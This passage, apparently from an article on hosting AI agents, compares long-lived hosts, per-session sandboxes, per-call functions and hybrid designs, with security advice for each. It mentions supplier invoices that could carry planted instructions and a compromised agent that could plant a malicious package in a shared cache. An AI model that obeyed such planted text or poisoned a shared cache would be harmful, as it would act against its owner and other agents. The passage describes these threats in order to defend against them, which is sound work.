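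| Evidence | Plentiful, but an attacker can alter it | On the machine until removal, then in outside logs | Almost entirely in outside logs |
| Idle cost | A machine that is always on | Memory or storage until the session times out | None for computing, a little for storage |

A long-lived host can cost almost nothing while idle if the owner would leave the computer on anyway. The effort needed to recover it is harder to predict, because it depends on how many credentials and undocumented changes have built up.

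### Pairing disposable computing with durable state

Most practical designs mix these approaches. The refund agent and Managed Agents keep a durable log outside their disposable environments, and Agyn keeps files there as well. Claude Cowork works in the user's folders but keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine. The virtual machine gets a limited token for one session, which can be revoked without affecting those credentials.

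OpenClaw can become a hybrid too if the owner turns on sandboxing. The gateway then keeps the chats and credentials while tools run in a separate environment. Sandboxing confines a malicious script better than the default setup does, but the gateway remains a long-lived target.

A hybrid is only as safe as the state it carries forward, so each kind of state needs its own rule. Programs, skills and instructions should be part of the image, where the agent can't change them. The user's own statements can persist as trusted memory, but anything from an outside document should keep a label and an expiry date. Caches should be easy to delete. Agents that share a cache of software packages should have read-only access to it, because one compromised agent could otherwise plant a malicious package for the others.

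An owner who needs a long-lived host can borrow from ephemeral functions by rebuilding the host on a schedule, perhaps once a month, from a written list of programs and settings, and restoring only the documents and memories worth keeping. The first rebuild will show which changes nobody added to the list.

Per-call functions suit short, self-contained jobs such as reading a receipt or looking up an order, particularly when the input comes from strangers. A per-session environment is better for programming or data analysis, where the agent needs the same files again within minutes.

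A long-lived host is reasonable when one trusted person needs an agent to work with local programs and logged-in websites. Suppose the shop's owner wants help matching supplier invoices to bank statements in an accounting program on an office computer. The owner is trusted, but the invoices come from outside and could contain planted instructions. OpenClaw's guidance for business use recommends a dedicated machine with its own user account and browser profile, and no personal logins. The owner should also give the agent read-only access to the bank and send any payment through the same kind of proxy that guards the refunds.
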